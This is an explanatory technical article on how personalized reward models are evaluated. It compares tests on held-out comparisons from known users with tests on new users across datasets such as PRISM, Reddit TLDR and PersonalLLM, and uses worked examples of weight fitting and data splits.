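# Held-out users and held-out comparisons in the evaluation of personalized reward models

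## Personalized reward models and the two questions a test can ask

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a candidate response and returns a number that is higher for responses people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these numbers to train AI assistants because people cannot read every response a language model produces in training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An ordinary reward model returns the same number no matter who sent the prompt. A personalized reward model also takes the person as an input and predicts which of two responses that person would choose.

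Researchers test a personalized reward model's predictions on choices kept out of training. These can be a few choices from people whose other choices were used in training, or all the choices from people left out of training. A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

### From comparisons to a reward

The basic data are comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and one person's choice between them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two short summaries. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used it to train a summarizer. The labelers preferred its summaries to those the posters had written themselves.

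A pick reveals which response won and nothing about the margin. The standard way to get from picks to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y':

P(y beats y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the parameters of r (usually a language model with a last layer that outputs one number) to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss on a comparison is 0.05 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is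 lower by 3.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose responses score 101 and 100 and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The model makes the same prediction for both prompts, so the hundred-point gap between the prompts is meaningless. This is why the usual tests of reward models have the model rank two responses to the same prompt.

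The formula also has no term for the person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

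A single Bradley–Terry model fit to this audience gives the first answer a lead of log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, which is practically a tie. The lead would be the same if every person were close to indifferent and picked the first answer 51% of the time. Pooling therefore loses the distinction between a crowd with firm, opposite tastes and one with hardly any preference.

This difference determines how much personalization can achieve. Person u prefers the first answer with probability p_u, and the average of p_u over everyone is p. Someone who must choose an answer before knowing who will receive it can please at best a share max(p, 1 − p) of people, which is 51% here. Someone who can choose afterwards can please at best a share equal to the average of max(p_u, 1 − p_u). That share is 100% if people have firm tastes, but still 51% if they are nearly indifferent. Barreto and colleagues also work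 out the case where everyone agrees, in which the extra flexibility of a personal model has no benefit and generally increases the number of training examples it needs.

### A reward with a personal part

The simplest personalized reward model is a weighted sum:

r_u(x,y) = w_u · R(x,y)

R(x,y), the shared part of the model, is a list of B numbers that the model computes the same way for everyone. The user part, w_u, is a list of B weights for person u. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call R a reward basis and make each person's weights non-negative with a sum of one. Barreto and colleagues arrived at the same architecture at about the same time. They call the numbers reward features and let the weights go negative, so that a person can dislike a feature.

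Suppose B = 2 and, for some prompt x, R(x,y) = (3, 1) and R(x,y') = (1, 2). Ana has weights (0.9, 0.1), so her rewards are 2.8 for y and 1.1 for y', and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 85% chance that she picks y. Ben has weights (0.1, 0.9), so his rewards are 1.2 and 1.9, and his chance of picking y is 33%. Nobody has to specify what the two numbers in R stand for. Training fits R to everyone's comparisons and, at the same time, fits each w_u to one person's comparisons.

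The shared part can be large because it is trained on data from the whole population. The user part has to be small, since one person may supply only a handful of comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only two weights per person. Other designs represent the user with something other than weights. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compresses a person's earlier comparisons into a vector that the reward model takes as an extra input. Some of the methods that *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares put a person's past choices, or a written summary of their tastes, in the model's context.

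### The data that recur

Four collections of comparisons turn up again and again in this literature, two from human beings and two from simulations.

**PRISM.** For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries write their own prompts, many about values or controversies, and rate the answers of 21 language models. Each rating carries its rater's pseudonymous ID, and researchers can convert the ratings into comparisons.

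**Reddit TLDR** contains the 64,832 summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Each labeler's worker ID serves as the user ID. Bose and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 labels, leaving 40 who average about 4,000 comparisons each.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) gathers eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scores them all with ten existing reward models. It simulates each person with a random set of weights on the ten scores, and that person prefers the response with the higher weighted sum.

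Poddar and colleagues built the simulated users in **UF-P** from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user judges by one attribute alone. UF-P-2 has two users, and UF-P-4 has four.

None of the four datasets is a neutral test. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers to agree with the researchers and monitored their agreement, so the differences of taste in Reddit TLDR are those that remained despite this training. In PersonalLLM, each simulated person's reward has exactly the form w_u · R(x,y), with B = 10, so a weighted-sum model starts with the right structure, which cannot be assumed with humans. Zollo and colleagues offer these simulated people as a hard enough exercise for developing methods, without claiming that they are faithful to human behaviour.

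### Accuracy and gain

The usual score is pairwise accuracy. For a person u with n_u test comparisons,

Acc(u) = (number of test comparisons where r_u(x,y⁺) > r_u(x,y⁻)) / n_u

Random guessing gets 50%, and the size of the margin between the two responses' scores does not matter. User-level accuracy, which Cai and colleagues report, is the average of Acc(u) over people, so everyone counts equally however much they rated. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead reports pooled accuracy, the share of all test comparisons that the model gets right. If the model gets 80% right for a person with 90 test comparisons and 50% for a person with 10, pooled accuracy is 77% and user-level accuracy is 65%. Xu and colleagues mix the two measures in the results table for their experiment on Chatbot Arena, a site where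 people vote on chatbot answers. They report pooled accuracy for two of the older methods and user-level accuracy for all the others.

A reward model can't predict real people's preferences with 100% accuracy. The researchers in Stiennon's team agreed with one another only 73% of the time when judging the same summaries. Disagreement between people limits the accuracy of a pooled model. A personalized model can in principle exceed that limit, but its accuracy is still limited by inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

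A high accuracy alone does not show that personalization helped, because a model can predict most choices just by knowing what people in general like. The quantity of interest is the gain:

gain = accuracy of the personalized model − accuracy of the non-personalized baseline

where the baseline is one Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons pooled, with no user part, and both models face the same test comparisons. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments on PersonalLLM, with simulated people absent from training, the LoRe model of Bose and colleagues scored 94.0% and the pooled baseline 89.0%, a gain of 5.0 points. An off-the-shelf reward model, never fitted to this population, scored 82.4%. Measured from there, LoRe's advantage would be 11.6 points, but more than half of it comes from learning the taste of the population as a whole.

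Some papers use the word differently. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) subtracts the accuracy with another user's reward from the accuracy with a person's own fitted reward. This is a fair check that the user-specific part of the reward belongs to that user. It is also easier to pass than a comparison with the average taste, since another user's taste may predict the person's choices worse than the average does.

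The gain depends heavily on which comparisons the test contains. Poddar and colleagues removed from UF-P the pairs on which all the simulated people agree. In their experiments with the small language model GPT-2, the pooled baseline then scored about 50% on UF-P-2 and their personalized model about 75%. But the two simulated people disagree on every remaining pair, so the pooled model was almost bound to score about 50%, because whichever response it favours matches only one person's preference.

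The advantage of personalization can shrink to very little when real people ask their own questions. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for blind conversations with several assistants. One assistant had learned a separate user part for each participant from that person's old ratings, and another had learned from everyone's ratings pooled. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personal version did only marginally better than the pooled one. The experiment compared finished assistants, not reward models, so it is only indirect evidence about the gain from personalizing a reward model. However, *PRISM-X* suggests that a pooled model can infer some of a person's taste from the prompt alone, because different people ask different things, and this would affect reward models too.

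### One table, two tests

The comparisons form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. Each cell contains A or B for the response that the person chose, or a question mark if the researcher hides that choice during training.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | ? | A | A | ? |
| Ben | B | ? | B | B | ? | A |
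| Chloe | A | B | A | ? | A | ? |
| Dev | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

(Real tables are mostly blank. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them will hardly ever share a column.)

The question marks in the rows of Ana, Ben and Chloe make up a known-user test, which measures how well the model predicts further choices by people it was trained on. Training has already produced weights for Ana from her four visible choices, and the test shows whether those weights also predict her choices on pairs she has not yet rated. Dev's row makes up a new-user test, because he was not in the training data. No w_Dev exists when training ends, and none of Dev's choices have shaped the shared part. If he cares about a quality that did not affect the choices in the other three rows, R may contain no number for it, and then no choice of weights will capture his taste.

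Barreto and colleagues call the two cases intra-user and inter-user generalisation, while Bose, Cai, Xu and their co-authors refer to seen and unseen users. Some papers add an "overall" column that averages the two scores, but readers can't use that average to answer either question. A method that can handle new users may also not have been tested on them. The model of Poddar and colleagues can take in a new person's comparisons, but Barreto and colleagues point out that the published experiments cover only known users.

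The term "unseen" also overstates how new these users are to the model. Cai and colleagues explain in a footnote that their unseen users provide a few preference examples at test time, and Xu and colleagues explicitly describe their setting as few-shot, not zero-shot. In the table, this means that the researcher finishes training, uncovers two of Dev's six cells, uses them to estimate w_Dev, and scores the model on the other four. The two uncovered cells are Dev's adaptation set, and the size of that set is k, here 2. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, k is about 4 on PRISM, 9 on PersonalLLM and 50 on Reddit TLDR, so an unseen Reddit TLDR user is absent from the training data but supplies about 50 comparisons of summaries before the model is scored.

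Engineers call the problem of serving someone with little or no history a cold start. The strict version is k = 0, which few of these tests cover. With no labels or other information, a weighted-sum model has to give Dev the same default weights as any other newcomer. The PRISM-X assistant works this way, with one generic user part for all unknown users. Two new users who send the same prompt then get the same ranking of responses, so any gain over the pooled baseline cannot come from knowledge of the person. A model can still personalize at k = 0 if it has other information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models in what it calls a zero-shot personalized setting, where the model receives a text about the user in place of labelled comparisons.

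## How the test data are divided

A researcher who builds a table like the one with Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev has to decide who takes Dev's role and which cells to hide. Bose and colleagues do this in two steps, and Cai and colleagues later reused their procedure. They first divide the people into known users and new users, then divide each person's comparisons into two parts. This gives four blocks of data:

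| | First part of each person's comparisons | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| **Known users** | Training block: fits the shared part and the known users' weights | Known-user test |
| **New users** | Adaptation sets: fit the new users' weights and nothing else | New-user test |

Training uses only the top-left block, and the shared part stays frozen afterwards. The training block must exclude the adaptation sets. Otherwise, Dev becomes a known user with a short history, and the shared part adjusts to his taste before the test.

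### The protocol on three datasets

Bose and colleagues apply this procedure to PRISM, Reddit TLDR and PersonalLLM, and the blocks come out very different in size:

| | Known / new users | Training comparisons per known user | Adaptation comparisons per new user | Test comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 / 643 | 3.84 on average | 3.87 on average | about 4 |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 / 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 | about 2,000 |
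| PersonalLLM | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 1,000 |

For PRISM, they drop every participant with fewer than six conversations and split the rest at random into two equal groups. They use half of each person's conversations for training or adaptation and the other half for testing. With about four test comparisons per person, each person's accuracy can take only a few values, such as 50% or 75%, so only the average over many people is informative.

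The six-conversation minimum reduces PRISM from 1,500 people to 1,286. Those who remain had at least 6 × 1,286 = 7,716 of the dataset's 8,011 conversations, so the 214 people removed had at most 295, an average of about 1.4 each. They are the closest PRISM has to cold-start users, and the filter excludes them from both tests. The "new users" in this experiment are new to the model, but each had at least six conversations in the study.

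(The same sum shows that the remaining participants average at most 6.2 conversations. This fits the average of six that Cai and colleagues report after the same filter, but not the seven in Bose and colleagues. The two teams also differ by one person, 1,287 against 1,286, perhaps because an odd number of people can't form two equal groups.)

In Reddit TLDR, where the filter is 50 labels, the researchers split each remaining worker's pairs evenly into a training part and a test part. They sample only 100 or 150 pairs from each known worker's training part and 50 from each new worker's, leaving most of the training data unused. Cai and colleagues explain that this imitates users who give limited feedback. But the workers who labeled those 50 pairs had judged thousands of summaries, so their choices may well be more consistent than those of someone who has rated only 50.

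The training blocks of the two human datasets are similar in size, with about 2,500 comparisons in PRISM and 2,000 or 3,000 in Reddit TLDR. But the PRISM comparisons come from 643 people and the Reddit TLDR comparisons from 20, so the shared part of the model is trained on a far wider range of tastes in PRISM and learns much less about each.

PersonalLLM needs no activity filter because its simulated people can answer any number of questions. Bose and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,402 prompts for testing, and all 2,000 simulated people judge every one of them. Of the eight responses to a prompt, each person compares the one they score highest with the one they score lowest. This pair has the widest score gap, so it should be easy to predict. Barreto and colleagues also use PersonalLLM, but they take the first two responses to each prompt and drop prompts on which two or fewer of the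 ten reward models disagree with the majority. Both choices make the test pairs harder to predict, so the accuracies in the two papers can't be compared.

### Where to cut one person's history

The second step, dividing a person's comparisons, can leak information. Suppose Dev rates four responses to one prompt and ranks them A, B, C, D. His ratings yield six comparisons. A random split may put "A beats B" and "B beats C" in his adaptation set and "A beats C" in his test set. The third comparison follows from the first two, so a model can predict it without learning anything about Dev's taste.

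Conversations with several turns create another leak. The prompt for a later turn includes the earlier exchange, so if the conversation continued from the response the person preferred, that prompt contains the answer to the earlier comparison. Keeping each conversation on one side of the split removes both problems. The risk is small anyway in PRISM as Bose and colleagues prepare it, because half of a person's conversations yields fewer than four comparisons, little more than one per conversation.

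Splitting the data by date is a stricter test than splitting it at random. The model learns from a person's earlier choices and has to predict later ones, as it would in real use, where the person may have moved on to other topics or changed their mind. A random split allows the model to learn from a conversation in March and predict one in February. Bose and colleagues say they aim to predict a user's future conversations, but they split the data at random and don't state whether the training half comes first.

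Few datasets are suitable for splitting by date. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) ends with a call for a large dataset of feedback from people who keep returning to a platform as the system changes. The PRISM-X experiment, in which assistants learned from two-year-old ratings, is a rare case of a long gap between the learning data and the test.

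### New people and new prompts

In the table with Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, every column contains at least one visible choice. Ana's choice on pair 3 is hidden, but Ben's and Chloe's are not. So the training data cover all six pairs, and both tests in that table ask about responses the model has already met. To test the model on a new prompt, the researcher needs a seventh column with nothing but question marks. Whether the user is new and whether the prompt is new are separate matters, which gives four cases:

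| | Someone rated the pair in training | Nobody rated the pair in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Known user** | Ana on pair 3 | Ana on pair 7 |
| **New user** | Dev on pair 1 | Dev on pair 7 |

Choices in the left column are easier to predict because training can fit the shared part of the model to those particular responses. For instance, the model can learn that most people disliked the second response in pair 1. This helps predict Dev's choice on pair 1 even if the model has learned nothing that carries over to other prompts.

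PersonalLLM belongs in the right column because its 1,000 test prompts are not used in training. It also tests known and new users on the same prompts, so a difference between their scores must come from the users. Barreto and colleagues use the same control in their main experiments, where they train on 60,829 examples from UltraFeedback and score both known and new simulated users on the same 985 test examples.

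PRISM falls into the right column almost automatically because participants wrote their own prompts. This means that new users also bring new topics, so on any one split, a lower score for new users could mean either that the model handles them badly or that this group happened to ask harder questions.

It is less clear whether the test pairs in Reddit TLDR are new. The data are split by worker, so if two workers rated the same pair of summaries, one worker's choice can be in the training block while the other's is in the new-user test. Bose and colleagues define their tests as covering pairs absent from the training data, but they describe no step in the Reddit TLDR split that removes posts a known worker has already rated.

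### Repeating the split

With only 20 new workers, a lucky draw could change the result. Bose et al. and Cai et al. therefore repeat every experiment 20 times with different random splits and report the mean and standard deviation. On Reddit TLDR, all 20 splits use the same 40 workers, and any two splits share half of their new workers on average. The standard deviation therefore reflects how results vary when these 40 workers are divided differently, but not how they would vary with a different group of workers. Simulations don't have this limit. Barreto et al. draw a new set of training users and 500 new test users for each of their five runs.

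Researchers also need some data for choosing settings, such as B, the number of outputs from the shared part. If they choose B by looking at the test blocks, the test scores come out too high. Bose and colleagues pick B from values between 2 and 50 with a separate validation set, but don't specify whose comparisons it contains. Barreto and colleagues hold back 10% of the training examples, which the training users have judged, and select the model with the lowest error on them. New users' choices don't influence this selection, so it doesn't inflate the scores on the new-user test. However, the model that works best for the training users may not be the one that adapts best to new users.

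### Models with no place for a newcomer

Some models can only be evaluated with the known-user test. For example, a model that stores a separate vector for Ana, Ben and Chloe under each person's ID has no vector for a new user, Dev, and no rule for making one. A researcher could give Dev the average of the other three vectors, but this would not use his adaptation set. The new-user test with an adaptation set requires a procedure that turns a few comparisons into a user part. Bose and colleagues fit new weights while keeping the shared part fixed, and Poddar and colleagues train a network that reads the comparisons and outputs a vector.

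There are awkward cases in between. Barreto and colleagues discuss a method by Park and colleagues (2024) that learns some of the shared parameters together with the vectors of all the people it is meant to serve. Adding Dev means running this joint step again with his comparisons included. To compare the method with their own, Barreto's team ran the joint step on the adaptation sets of their 500 held-out users. Those people's test choices remained hidden, but their adaptation sets had by then shaped the shared part, so they were no longer new users in the strict sense. (The extra access didn't help much: the method did worse than the pooled baseline.)

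Barreto and colleagues also included ten of a simulated user's comparisons in prompts to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose language models from 2024. These models had not been trained on the other users' choices, so every user was new and there were no known users to compare with.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a method that can be applied to new users as easily as to known ones. A language model uses a person's past comparisons to write a short description of their tastes, called a persona. The persona and the most informative of those comparisons then go into the reward model's prompt. Cai and colleagues tested a prompting version and a fine-tuned version on both known and new users. Because the method is slow, they used only a random quarter of each person's test comparisons.

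The same paper introduces PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark with 854 users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. For a persona method, the kind of test a score represents depends on whether the reward model was fine-tuned on comparisons from the users in the test. Scores for a fine-tuned model and a prompted one can therefore represent different kinds of test, even if both models receive identical personas for the same 854 people.

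### The 61.49% of Poddar and colleagues

Poddar and colleagues report 61.49% accuracy on UF-P-4 for the version of their model built on GPT-2. UF-P-4 has four simulated users, who judge by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness respectively. This figure is the basis for Barreto and colleagues' remark that the published experiments cover only known users.

The original paper uses the same four users for training and testing. This can be confusing because the model never receives a user's ID. For each test comparison, it gets two to eight other comparisons by the same user and has to infer the user's taste from them. Poddar and colleagues draw these from a pool of 100 and liken them to a fixed set of survey questions. They list this as a limitation, since real feedback would come up naturally in conversation.

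The test looks like a new-user test with a small k, but its users also appear in the training data. This makes the model's task much easier than learning a new user's preferences. The model has already learned to recognize honesty and helpfulness in training, so the survey answers only have to identify which of the four users is answering. In principle, two well-chosen questions with two possible answers each are enough for that.

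In one experiment meant to address new users, Poddar and colleagues flip some of the survey answers at random. They suggest that this shows how the model would handle new people whose preferences resemble those in training but who answer a little differently. The model stays ahead of earlier methods with 25% of the answers flipped. At 50%, the answers carry no information, and the model does no better than the pooled baseline. This is useful evidence about careless answers, but the choices to be predicted still come from the same four users, so the experiment can't show how the model would handle someone who cares about a fifth quality, such as brevity.

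Barreto and colleagues obtained 61.61% accuracy on UF-P-4 with their own model, following the original protocol as closely as they could. After training on the four users, they deleted each user's weights and estimated new ones from k held-out comparisons, with k between two and eight. They averaged the accuracy over users, values of k and five random draws. The shared part of the model still reflected the users' earlier choices, as it would if Ana opened a second account.

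The 0.12-point gap doesn't establish which reward model is better. Poddar and colleagues drew a new set of survey answers for every test comparison, whereas Barreto's team used one set for all of them. The underlying language models also differ, as one is GPT-2 and the other is the newer Gemma 2B. Barreto and colleagues conclude only that the two reward models perform comparably on known users.

### What makes a simulated person new

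A new real user is a different person, but a simulated user is only a rule for choosing between responses, and two simulated users can have the same rule. If a researcher added a fifth user to UF-P-4 who also judged by honesty, only the user's ID would be new. A proper new-user test on that dataset would have to train on users who judge by three of the four qualities and test on the user who judges by the fourth.

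Most simulations instead draw the new users from the same distribution as the known ones. In the main experiments of Barreto and colleagues, each simulated person likes or dislikes each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different people. A parameter p sets the chance that a person likes any given feature, so it affects both how much people agree and how often a new user exactly matches someone in training. With 60 training users, fewer than 1% of new users match at p = 0.5, about 5% at the default of p = 0.7, and about three quarters at p = 0.9375, the most uniform population the paper describes.

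Even a new user who isn't a copy of a training user is a new combination of the same 13 likes and dislikes. If the shared part of the model has learned all 13 features, those features are enough to describe any of the 8,192 possible users. Barreto and colleagues make the test somewhat harder in another experiment, where they keep p at 0.65 for the new users and vary it for the training users. Both models lose accuracy, the pooled baseline much more than the personalized one. However, the 13 features stay the same, so the experiment tests a change in how common each taste is without introducing any new tastes.

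The simulated people that Bose and colleagues create from PersonalLLM have the same property. Their weights on the ten reward models come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random weights that sum to one. Its parameter α sets how evenly the weight is spread. The expected sum of the squared weights is (1 + α) / (1 + 10α), and the largest weight can't be smaller than the sum of the squares. So on average the largest weight is at least:

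- 0.99 for α = 0.001, which they call "very diverse"
- 0.92 for α = 0.01, "moderately diverse"
- 0.55 for α = 0.1, "near uniform", although ten equal weights would be 0.1 each

In the "very diverse" population, almost every user follows just one of ten reward models. With 1,000 known users, a new user therefore has nearly the same preferences as about 100 people in the training block. Unsurprisingly, the accuracy of the paper's model on known and new users differs by at most one point in all three populations.

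The hardest version leaves out an entire reward model. Barreto and colleagues treat each of the ten reward models in PersonalLLM as a user, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each has been the test user. They do the same with eight public reward models on UltraFeedback. The left-out model's preferences may not be a combination of the others', so this comes closest to testing on an unfamiliar user. Their personalized model matched or beat the pooled baseline in most cases, with 50 comparisons for adaptation.

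That result rests on only 18 held-out users, and they differ less from the training users than they might. Each reward model reflects the average preferences of many people, so the models tend to agree, which is why the researchers removed examples with little disagreement. In the UltraFeedback experiment, six of the eight models also come in pairs from the same publisher. Holding out one model of a pair leaves the other, which may be closely related, in the training data.

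## How a new user's comparisons become a personal reward

To score a model on Dev, the new user in the earlier table, the researcher must first turn Dev's adaptation set into a user part. Some methods run an optimizer on his comparisons, some pass them through a trained network, and some put text about him into a prompt. Two methods can make opposite predictions from the same few comparisons.

### Fitting weights to fixed base rewards

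Bose and colleagues find a new user's weights by minimizing the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the base rewards held fixed. Write d for R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻), the list of differences between the chosen and the rejected response on each base reward. Dev's weights are then

w_Dev = the w that minimizes Σ log(1 + e^(−w·d)), where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one

The sum runs over Dev's adaptation set. In the experiments, a pretrained reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a linear map turns those into the B base rewards. Both stay frozen. If B is 10, the map has 40,960 learned numbers, while Dev has ten weights, nine of which determine the tenth. After the fit, a developer only needs to store those ten weights for him.

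With B = 2, the weights are (w, 1 − w), so only w has to be found. Suppose Dev has made three choices, for which d is (1, −1), (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). In the first two, Dev chose the response that scores higher on the first base reward, and in the third, the one that scores higher on the second. In the table below, a positive margin w·d means the model predicts Dev's choice correctly. The last column is for a new pair of responses, y and y', where y scores 0.2 lower on the first base reward and 1.5 higher on the second.

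| w | Margins on Dev's three choices | Loss | Margin of y over y' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.656 | +0.65 |
| 0.57 | 0.14, 0.93, 0.14 | 1.581 | +0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.60, 1.50, −0.20 | 1.437 | +0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.90, 1.88, −0.43 | 1.412 | −0.12 |
| 1.00 | 1.00, 2.00, −0.50 | 1.414 | −0.20 |

The loss is lowest near w = 0.95. Equal weights give a 66% chance that Dev picks y, and the fitted weights give 47%, so the prediction flips. The evidence for this flip is very weak. The prediction changes at w = 0.88, where the loss is 1.417, and the fitted weights make Dev's three choices only about 0.5% more probable than the weights at that point. A test of pairwise accuracy still counts the prediction only as right or wrong.

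The fitted weights also mispredict Dev's third choice, although any w between 0.5 and 0.67 predicts all three correctly. Those values leave small margins on at least two of the choices, and the loss penalizes small margins as well as wrong predictions. Because the weights must sum to one, the optimizer can't enlarge all the margins at once.

Barreto and colleagues drop these constraints, which turns the fit into ordinary logistic regression. Weights of (4, 3) then give margins of 1, 6.5 and 1 on Dev's choices, and weights of (40, 30) give margins ten times as large. Because larger weights can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, there are no best weights, and the optimizer keeps increasing them until a penalty or a step limit stops it. All weights that get Dev's three choices right also favour y in the new pair, so the prediction reverses again.

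This problem usually disappears when a person supplies many comparisons that are not perfectly consistent. But if there are at least as many base rewards as comparisons, unconstrained weights can almost always fit every choice perfectly. Bose and colleagues consider up to 50 base rewards, while a new PRISM user in their experiments supplies about four comparisons. With so little data, the constraint on the weights can influence a prediction as much as the person's choices do.

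PAL, one of the methods Bose and colleagues compare with LoRe, also fits weights to frozen components, but its components are prototype users. In one version, each prototype is a point in a space that also contains the responses. This version represents a new user as a weighted mix of the prototypes, and the reward depends on the distance between a response and that mix. Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL is a special case of the weighted sum.

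### A short step from a learned starting point

Cai and colleagues also put weights on shared base rewards, but they don't run the fit all the way to its minimum. In their method, meta reward modeling (MRM), every user starts from the same learned weights w₀ and takes one or a few steps that reduce the loss on their own comparisons:

w_u = w₀ − α · (gradient of user u's loss at w₀)

A user with no comparisons keeps w₀, and one with only a few stays close to it. In the example with Dev's three choices, let w₀ be (0.5, 0.5) and the step size α be 0.1. One step changes the weights to (0.59, 0.48), and the margin of y over y' falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. MRM would therefore still predict y, whereas the full fit under LoRe's constraints predicts y'.

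During training, the researchers simulate this step on known users. They split each person's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%), adapt w₀ on the support set and measure the loss of the adapted weights on the query set. They then change w₀ and the base rewards to reduce that loss. This favours base rewards that work well after a small adjustment. When they instead trained each person's weights separately in an ablation on PRISM, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

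This training gives more weight to users with a high query loss. Cai and colleagues multiply each loss by a factor that depends on how far it is above or below a threshold, which is roughly the median loss of the users in the batch. With their settings, the factor is 0.88 for a loss 1 above the threshold and 0.12 for a loss 1 below it. This is meant to keep w₀ and the base rewards from working well only for users who are easy to predict.

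The rehearsal differs from the test in the number of comparisons it uses per user. On Reddit TLDR, known users have 100 or 150 training comparisons each, and the rehearsal uses a tenth of them, 10 or 15, whereas new users supply 50. On PRISM, if known users have about four training comparisons each, as in Bose and colleagues' version of the data, a tenth is less than one, so the rehearsal presumably uses one.

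The steps are also very small. Cai and colleagues take one step with the Adam optimizer, using a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on Reddit TLDR. Adam rescales the gradient so that its first step changes each weight by almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. MRM has two weights per user. If Adam starts afresh for each user, each weight on PRISM ends up 0.001 above or below its starting value, so only four pairs of weights are possible.

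Such small changes can still affect predictions if the two base rewards are large and nearly cancel out at w₀. Training could produce base rewards like that, but high accuracy doesn't show that it has, because a model with a well-trained shared part could also score highly while the step does almost nothing. Reversing a new user's labels and checking whether the predictions change would help tell these cases apart.

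### An encoder that reads the comparisons

Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains a reward model together with an encoder, a network that turns comparisons into a vector. Both are frozen by the time a new user such as Dev arrives, and a single pass through the encoder produces his vector without an optimizer. A developer can store the vector or recompute it from Dev's comparisons.

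During training, the encoder adds random noise to the vectors. Bose and colleagues explain that this pushes the reward model to give meaningful rewards throughout the space of possible vectors, including regions with no known users. However, nothing in the procedure checks that Dev's vector reproduces the choices he has just made. Unlike an optimizer, which works directly on those choices, the encoder can only apply what it learned from other people's comparisons.

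*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines an encoder with weights on base rewards. The method, called variational reward factorization (VRF), keeps the encoder and the base rewards frozen and computes a new user's weights in three steps:

1. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over a 64-dimensional space of preferences. The distribution has a mean and a standard deviation in every dimension.
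2. VRF combines these distributions into one for the person. The combined mean is an average of the individual means, each weighted by 1/variance, and the combined variance is 1 divided by the sum of those weights.
3. Each base reward has its own distribution in the same space. VRF measures how far the person's distribution is from each of these and gives nearby base rewards more weight.

In a one-dimensional example, two comparisons have means of 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Their weights are the inverse variances, 1 and 0.25, so the more certain comparison counts four times as much. The combined mean is (1 × 1 + 0.25 × 3) / 1.25 = 1.4, and the combined variance is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

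The distance in the third step is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, averaged over the dimensions. Each base reward's weight is proportional to e^(−distance/τ). If Dev is at a distance of 0.2 from one base reward and 0.6 from another, his weights are (0.60, 0.40) for τ = 1 and (0.98, 0.02) for τ = 0.1. Lowering τ can therefore change a personal reward from a mixture of base rewards to almost a single one. The researchers tried both values.

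The combined variance is meant to measure the model's uncertainty about a person. It always shrinks as comparisons are added. But it depends only on the individual variances, so it doesn't increase when comparisons contradict each other. Two comparisons with standard deviations of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5 whether their means are −3 and 3 or both 0.

The paper describes two PRISM participants, each with ten comparisons, and attributes one participant's greater uncertainty to preferences spread over five styles. Under the formula, however, this extra uncertainty can come only from how the encoder processes each comparison separately, not from differences between the comparisons.

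For given weights, VRF's treatment of uncertainty can't change which response the model predicts either. The method divides the margin between two responses by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is larger when the base rewards disagree about the pair. This moves the probability towards 50% but never past it. For Dev's new pair with equal weights, s² is 0.72, and the probability of y falls from 66% to 64%. Such changes don't affect pairwise accuracy. The paper reports separate calibration scores to test whether they help, by checking whether choices given a 64% probability happen 64% of the time.

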